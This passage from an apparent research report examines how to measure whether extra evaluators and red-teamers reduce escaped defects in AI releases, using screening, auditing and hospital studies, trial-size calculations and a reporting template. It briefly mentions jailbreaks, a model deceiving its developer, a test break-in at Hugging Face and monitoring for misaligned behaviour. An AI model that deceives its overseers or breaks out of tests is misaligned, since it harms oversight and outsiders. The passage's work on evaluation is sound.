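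The number of human readings fell by almost half and the results were at least as good, probably because the AI system examined every image differently and directed the second radiologist to the women most at risk. An AI developer could similarly use automated tests to decide where a second human evaluator should spend time. Unlike radiologists, the developer would have to watch for tools that share the blind spots of the model under test because they are built on it or on a similar model.

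MASAI also shows that detections can rise much more than escapes fall. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have surfaced within the follow-up period, though finding them early may still have been valuable. Similarly, if an extra evaluator finds seven more defects in an AI model, the number of escaped defects reported over the next 90 days could easily fall by only one.

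### Who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories have to hire a private firm each year to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. Every factory had one auditor at a time, so the experiment changed the auditor's independence but not the number of auditors.

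About half of the factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. They also sent other people to repeat a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

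Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met a pollution limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the problem was incentives, not skill. Factories responded by cutting pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

This is strong evidence for institutional independence, but it doesn't show which part of that independence matters. The researchers simultaneously changed who chose the auditor, who paid, and whether anybody checked the results. Repeat measurements alone might have produced much of the improvement. Honest reports also mattered because they went to a regulator that could punish factories.

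The Gujarat experiment suggests that the Illinois law on AI audits may not do enough to keep auditors impartial, because it only forbids developers to tie an auditor's payment to the result. Gujarat's auditors had a reason to write clean reports even without a bonus, because they knew that the factory would decide whether to hire them again.

### What carries over to AI releases

The finding about shared mistakes should also apply to red-teamers, because it doesn't depend on having a fixed list of defects. The size of the effect will differ, so Knight and Leveson's factor of ten isn't a reliable estimate for them.

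The Gujarat result applies most directly to audits. An auditor who wants another contract can be lenient about whether a developer followed its safety policy, much as Gujarat's auditors were lenient about soot emissions. Red-teamers have less room to be lenient, since a jailbreak either works or doesn't, but a red-teamer who depends on the developer may agree too readily that a finding doesn't count.

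Blinded second reading should help when evaluators judge the same material, for instance when deciding whether a set of answers breaks the developer's policy. That task is fairly close to what radiologists do. Blinded second reading is less likely to help when evaluators are inventing attacks and can learn from each other's techniques.

The sizes of the gains from adding checkers in these fields don't carry over to AI model releases. Schneider and colleagues could calculate the share of faults found because they had planted them all. Two radiologists both examine the same few images in full, so the second mostly catches what the first overlooked or misjudged. Red-teamers have to search for defects, so a second one could add much more than a second radiologist, or almost nothing, depending on where they look. Porter's result that two reviewers did as well as four is similarly limited to code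 short enough for one person to read in an afternoon.

AI releases also lack the follow-up that makes the screening studies convincing. A woman with an interval cancer will nearly always see a doctor, and researchers can match her diagnosis to her earlier mammogram. Someone who finds a defect in an AI model may tell nobody, sometimes in order to exploit it.

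## Designing a comparison and deciding whether to add an evaluator

The number of defects people find after launch depends on how many people look for them, and the models people examine most closely after launch tend to have had the most evaluators beforehand. Models with more evaluators could therefore have more defects reported after launch, even if every evaluator helped.

### Why comparing releases misleads

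Suppose each evaluator cuts escaped defects by a fifth. A minor update that would have 5 escaped defects without evaluators gets one evaluator and has 4. A flagship model that would have 20 gets four evaluators and has about 8 (20 × 0.8⁴). The flagship has more evaluators and twice as many escaped defects, even though its evaluators prevented about 12 and the update's evaluator prevented one.

Several causes could produce a misleading pattern like this:

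- A riskier model has more ways to go wrong, and it also leads the developer to hire more evaluators.
- A model with many expected users gets more evaluators, and those users later run into more of its defects.
- A worrying result in the developer's own tests can prompt it to call in another evaluator. Outsiders can't adjust for this because they never hear about the result.
- A careful developer hires more evaluators and also does more testing in-house. This makes evaluators look more useful than they are.
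- Evaluators who stay interested after launch find more defects themselves, as CAISI did with ChatGPT agent.

The EU's code of practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, tells developers to use outside evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or they can't find anyone qualified. It also lists the number of users as a source of risk. This policy is sensible, but it reinforces the link between risk and outside evaluation, so models with outside evaluators will differ from models without them.

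The same problem arises in hospitals, where those that scan more patients for blood clots find more of them. *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) examined clots after surgery in 2,786 American hospitals. After adjusting for patients' risk, the quarter of hospitals that scanned most often found 13.5 clots per 1,000 patients, compared with 5.0 in the quarter that scanned least. Hospitals with the best quality scores gave preventive treatment slightly more often than those with the worst, yet recorded more clots (6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8).

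One remedy is to search every release equally hard after launch. A research group could pay the same team to spend 100 hours on a stored copy of each launch version, without telling the team how many evaluators had tested it. The group would need to record the team's findings separately from public reports, which would still depend on the model's popularity. Equal searching wouldn't correct for risky models having more defects to begin with. Researchers can partly adjust for that using capability scores, but they shouldn't adjust for the number of defects fixed before launch, because evaluators are supposed to help by getting defects fixed.

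### Random assignment

The most convincing design is to give every release its usual testing, then toss a coin to decide whether one more organisation also evaluates it. Because the toss doesn't depend on how risky or popular the model is, the two groups should differ only in the extra evaluator, given enough releases. If a developer gets worried and adds an evaluator to a release that wasn't assigned one, analysts should still count that release in its original group. Otherwise the developer's worries would bias the comparison again.

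Releases that are not randomly assigned a new evaluator should ideally get the same number of extra hours from an existing one. The experiment would then test whether adding a new organisation is better than getting more work from an existing one, which is closer to the choice a developer faces.

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so adding an evaluator to 15 releases would cost $4.5 million to $9 million. Giving the other group matching hours of testing could cost as much again. The ethical objection to the experiment is fairly weak if no release gets less testing than usual and there is real doubt about whether the extra evaluator helps. Testing in areas where one missed defect could kill many people, such as biological weapons, should always include the extra evaluator and stay out of the experiment.

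A developer can also randomise within a single release. It could pair similar subjects, such as fraud and impersonation, and toss a coin to decide which of each pair gets the extra evaluator. Both groups of subjects then have the same model, launch date and users. The main difficulty is that a fix prompted by a fraud finding may also protect against impersonation, which would make the evaluator look less useful than it was. Universal jailbreaks pose the same problem because they work across subjects, so studying them probably requires randomising whole releases.

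### Withholding one evaluator's report

If the developer can't leave an evaluator out, it can delay reading that evaluator's report. Evaluators A, B and C test the same frozen version, as in the sealed phase described earlier, and a third party holds C's list of defects. The developer fixes what A and B found and prepares a version it would be willing to launch. It then opens C's list for the first time and checks that version for the defects on it. Any that remain would have reached the public without C.

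Suppose C reported 12 defects, A and B had already found 7 of them, and the fixes for those 7 also stopped one of the other 5. C therefore prevented 4 defects from reaching the public, assuming the developer can fix them. This count is useful even for a single model, unlike a comparison of releases. But some of the 4 might never have been noticed after launch, so recorded escapes would probably fall by less than 4.

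The main drawback is delay. The developer has to wait for C's list and then do a second round of fixes, so opening the list two weeks later could postpone the launch by about two weeks. The developer also has to promise not to launch until it has read the list and dealt with anything serious. Keeping the list sealed until after launch would measure escapes more directly, but it would expose the public to defects that somebody already knew about, which is hard to justify.

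C may also find a defect too serious to leave unreported. The parties should agree beforehand on a severity level above which the third party tells the developer the same day. A small repair team can then work on the defect without telling A, B or the staff who handle their reports. A and B keep evaluating the frozen version, so the analyst can still see whether they would have found the defect. If it affects a model already public, the developer should fix that model immediately, even if doing so reveals the secret and ruins part of the experiment.

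A research agreement can't override reporting laws either. From January 2028, Illinois will give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). Ordinary red-teaming findings probably won't qualify. A model's deception of its developer counts as an incident only if it happens outside a controlled test, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). A test that harms outsiders, like the break-in at Hugging Face, could qualify.

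### Planting defects in a real test

Planted defects can reveal what all three evaluators missed, which withholding a report can't do. Putting them into a real release test also avoids one weakness of the auditing games, where everybody knew there was something to find. The developer gives evaluators several copies of the model, some of them altered, and tells them only that some copies may contain planted defects.

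Planting defects takes training time, and evaluators spend hours chasing artificial problems. If they spend a fifth of a 100-hour test on planted defects, they have 80 hours left for the real model. There is also a small risk that the developer releases an altered copy by mistake. Planted defects should therefore be harmless oddities rather than real help with weapons, and someone should check the launch version against a list of altered copies.

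A cheaper version uses defects that occurred naturally. The developer can undo the fixes for some old defects in a test copy, or give a candidate evaluator a stored copy of the previous release, whose escaped defects are now known. Finding 4 of the 10 defects that escaped last time would be good evidence that the candidate searches where the existing evaluators didn't. The test is fair only for unpublished defects, since the candidate could have read about the others.

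### When a law or contract changes the number

The weakest design compares releases before and after something outside the developer's control changes the number of evaluators. It costs little and doesn't withhold testing from anyone, but models, safeguards and attackers' tools all change at the same time.

Such a comparison could easily go wrong in Illinois. Mandatory audits and incident reports both begin on January 1, 2028, so the state's count of incidents will rise from zero even if the audits work perfectly. The Attorney General must report the incidents to lawmakers by January 2029, according to Mondaq's *Illinois SB 315*, but the report will be anonymised, so researchers may not be able to match incidents to releases. They would need to start their own counts well before 2028. Developers below the law's revenue threshold could serve as a comparison group, although their models probably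 differ in other ways.

A new California law may make it possible to test the effect of removing an evaluator. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* describes the law, AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. If the ban covers red-teamers, and small firms are slow to register, some releases could lose an evaluator for reasons unrelated to the model.

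The EU code's exemption for developers who can't find a qualified evaluator might be even more useful. If an evaluator is fully booked in March and free in May, some releases will go without outside testing more or less by chance. A researcher would need to check that the developer did search, and that evaluators hadn't turned the job down because of the model itself.

### How many releases a trial needs

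Suppose releases average 10 escaped defects, and researchers hope an extra evaluator will cut this to 7. They want an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real (80% power) and at most a 5% chance of finding a difference if there is none (the 5% significance level).

The simplest assumption is that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events happening at a steady rate and has a variance equal to its mean. The standard formula, given by Cundill and Alexander (2015), in *Sample size calculations for skewed distributions*, then works out as

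releases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10 + 7) / (10 − 7)² = 14.8

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The 10 and 7 are the two variances, and the denominator is the square of the difference researchers want to detect. The trial therefore needs 15 releases with the extra evaluator and 15 without.

Real counts nearly always vary more than this because releases differ in users, abilities and safeguards. If the variance is three times the mean, the trial needs three times as many releases, or about 44 in each group (3 × 14.8 = 44.4). The variance is easy to underestimate. *Temperature-controlled Laminar Airflow (TLA) in symptomatic severe asthma* describes a trial planned for 222 patients using a Poisson model. The variance turned out to be 2.3 times what the model assumed, so the trial would have needed more than twice as many patients.

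| Fall in escaped defects per release | Releases per group, Poisson | Releases per group, variance three times the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 5 | 5 | 14 |
| 10 to 7 | 15 | 44 |
| 10 to 9 | 149 | 447 |

No single developer makes enough major releases for this trial. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts 24 flagship releases from seven developers in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. At the 2026 rate, each developer makes six or seven a year on average. The Poisson version of the trial would take one developer about four and a half years, and the more realistic version would take more than 13. By then the models and evaluators would have changed so much that the result would hardly apply.

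A one-year trial at one developer would have about three releases in each group. Even if defect counts followed a Poisson distribution, the trial would have only a 24% chance of detecting a fall from 10 to 7 defects per release. Finding no significant difference would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the evaluator helped.

Counting every update as a separate release adds little evidence, because closely related models will share many defects. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, for example, lists GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card, along with October updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 run on the same underlying model and should probably count as one release too.

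If all seven developers joined a trial, they could reach 30 releases in about eight months and 88 in just under two years. This seems feasible, though the developers would have to agree on how to count defects, and releases should be randomized separately within each developer.

Randomising subjects within releases also helps. Suppose half of each release's subjects get the extra evaluator, and that half averages 3.5 escapes while the other averages 5. Detecting this difference still takes about 30 releases, but large differences between releases no longer raise that number to 88, because each release is compared with itself. The subjects in each pair have to be about equally prone to defects.

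Withholding a report is the most practical design for a single developer because it produces a result for every release. After three or four releases, the developer will know roughly how many additional defects each evaluator finds, but not how many of those defects would have harmed anyone.

### Choosing what to buy

A developer deciding how to spend next month's testing budget can't wait for a trial. It should first look at its repair queue. If serious defects are already waiting for a fix, the money should go on engineers, since another search would mostly lengthen the queue. After that, it can work through these questions in order:

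1. Has anyone outside the company tested the exact version that will launch, with its filters and tools, and retried the known attacks on it? If not, pay for a retest. It is usually the cheapest option, and no earlier test can reveal a mistake in the final set-up.
2. Were the existing evaluators still finding new defects in their last few days? If so, give them more time, because they have already paid the start-up cost.
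3. If they had stopped finding defects, did they run out of ideas or lack access? Ask each one which tests it wanted to run but couldn't. Specific answers favour deeper access.
4. If access wasn't the problem, do their lists mostly overlap, or did the last release's escapes have something in common that nobody's method looks for? Either favours a different method, which an existing evaluator may be able to supply.
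5. Is there an important subject that no current evaluator understands, or did each evaluator find many defects that the others missed? Then hire another evaluator, provided enough weeks remain for it to get started.
6. Did most past escapes appear only in heavy everyday use or after updates? Then spend more on monitoring after launch.

The order is a default, and a developer should skip ahead if the evidence is much stronger in some areas than in others. For example, testing a dangerous ability that nobody has tested matters more than giving a fourth week to evaluators who are still finding minor defects.

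Each choice can also turn out to be wrong, and the developer can usually tell from the next set of results:

| Choice | Signs that it was the wrong one |
|---|---|
| Retest of the final configuration | All the old attacks fail, and the escapes after launch come from new ones |
| More time | New findings dry up within days, or the extra reports repeat old ones |
| Deeper access | Evaluators barely use it, or find only weaknesses that no outsider could reach |
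| A different method | It finds the same defects as before, or misses old defects of the kind it was meant to catch |
| Another evaluator | Most of its hours go on set-up, or nearly all its findings are duplicates |
| More monitoring | Alerts arrive after the harm, or nobody has time to investigate them |

Suppose a developer has two evaluators with good access and 100 hours of further testing to assign. An outside firm has already retested the launch version. Evaluator A found 6 new defects in its first week, 4 in its second and 1 in its third. Evaluator B found 10, of which A had found 9. More time for A would probably yield one defect or none, and another evaluator like B would add about as little. Of the 8 defects that testing missed in the last release, 5 involved the model's use of outside software, which neither evaluator tests. The developer should spend the 100 hours on someone who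 can test it. If A has a suitable specialist, it can probably start sooner than a new firm.

The retest comes first partly because test results go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop holding. Routine internal tests won't necessarily replace the retest. OpenAI ran its standard evaluations of the August update to GPT-5.6 without system-level safeguards, to check the model's underlying behaviour. That is a reasonable way to test the model, but it can't catch a misconfigured filter.

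Monitoring can catch defects that no evaluator thought of, because it covers what users actually do. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools, which it says takes significant compute. Monitoring is a poor substitute for testing where a single successful misuse does irreversible damage, since an alert can't undo the disclosure of a weapon recipe. Monitoring will also raise the number of escaped defects on record, much as scanning more patients raised hospitals' recorded clot rates, and that rise isn't evidence that a developer's evaluators have got worse.

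### A reporting template

Later comparisons will be possible only if developers record the same facts about every release. The first part of this template needs one copy for each evaluator, including those that found nothing:

| Field | What to report |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | Name, or a code that stays the same across releases; who chose it and who paid |
| Reason for hiring | Routine, required by law, chosen at random, or prompted by a worrying result |
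| Work done | Subjects, methods, hours, queries and dates |
| Access | Model version, safeguards, and what the evaluator could see or change |
| Prior knowledge | Other evaluators' findings or lists of known defects it had seen, and when |
| Findings | Number of distinct defects at each severity level, and how many nobody else found |
| Outcome | Number fixed, number left in, and who retested the fixes |

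The second part needs one copy for each release:

| Field | What to report |
|---|---|
| Launch version | Changes since the last outside test, and any later updates |
| Known defects at launch | Number at each severity level, from a list lodged with a third party |
| Escaped defects within 90 days | Number at each severity level, by source of report |
| Scrutiny after launch | Users, days available, bounty payments, and hours of any standard search |

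Developers are less likely to volunteer their reason for hiring an evaluator than any other field, though it may be the most useful one for a later study. Without it, nobody can distinguish releases that routinely got a fifth evaluator from those that got one because something looked wrong.

None of these fields requires describing an attack. A developer could publish the counts immediately and give a third party the details needed to check for duplicates.

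A fixed format would also make declines harder to obscure. Simula found that Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 disclosed several declines in safety quietly, under a reassuring headline, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 documentation contained comparable declines. If every card had the same table, a reader could compare two releases and see what had got worse.

The template would fit well in the transparency reports that Illinois will require. A sentence naming two firms might satisfy the state's rule on disclosing outside evaluators' involvement, but a state agency or an industry body could recommend the template instead. Developers already have nearly all the information needed to fill it in.
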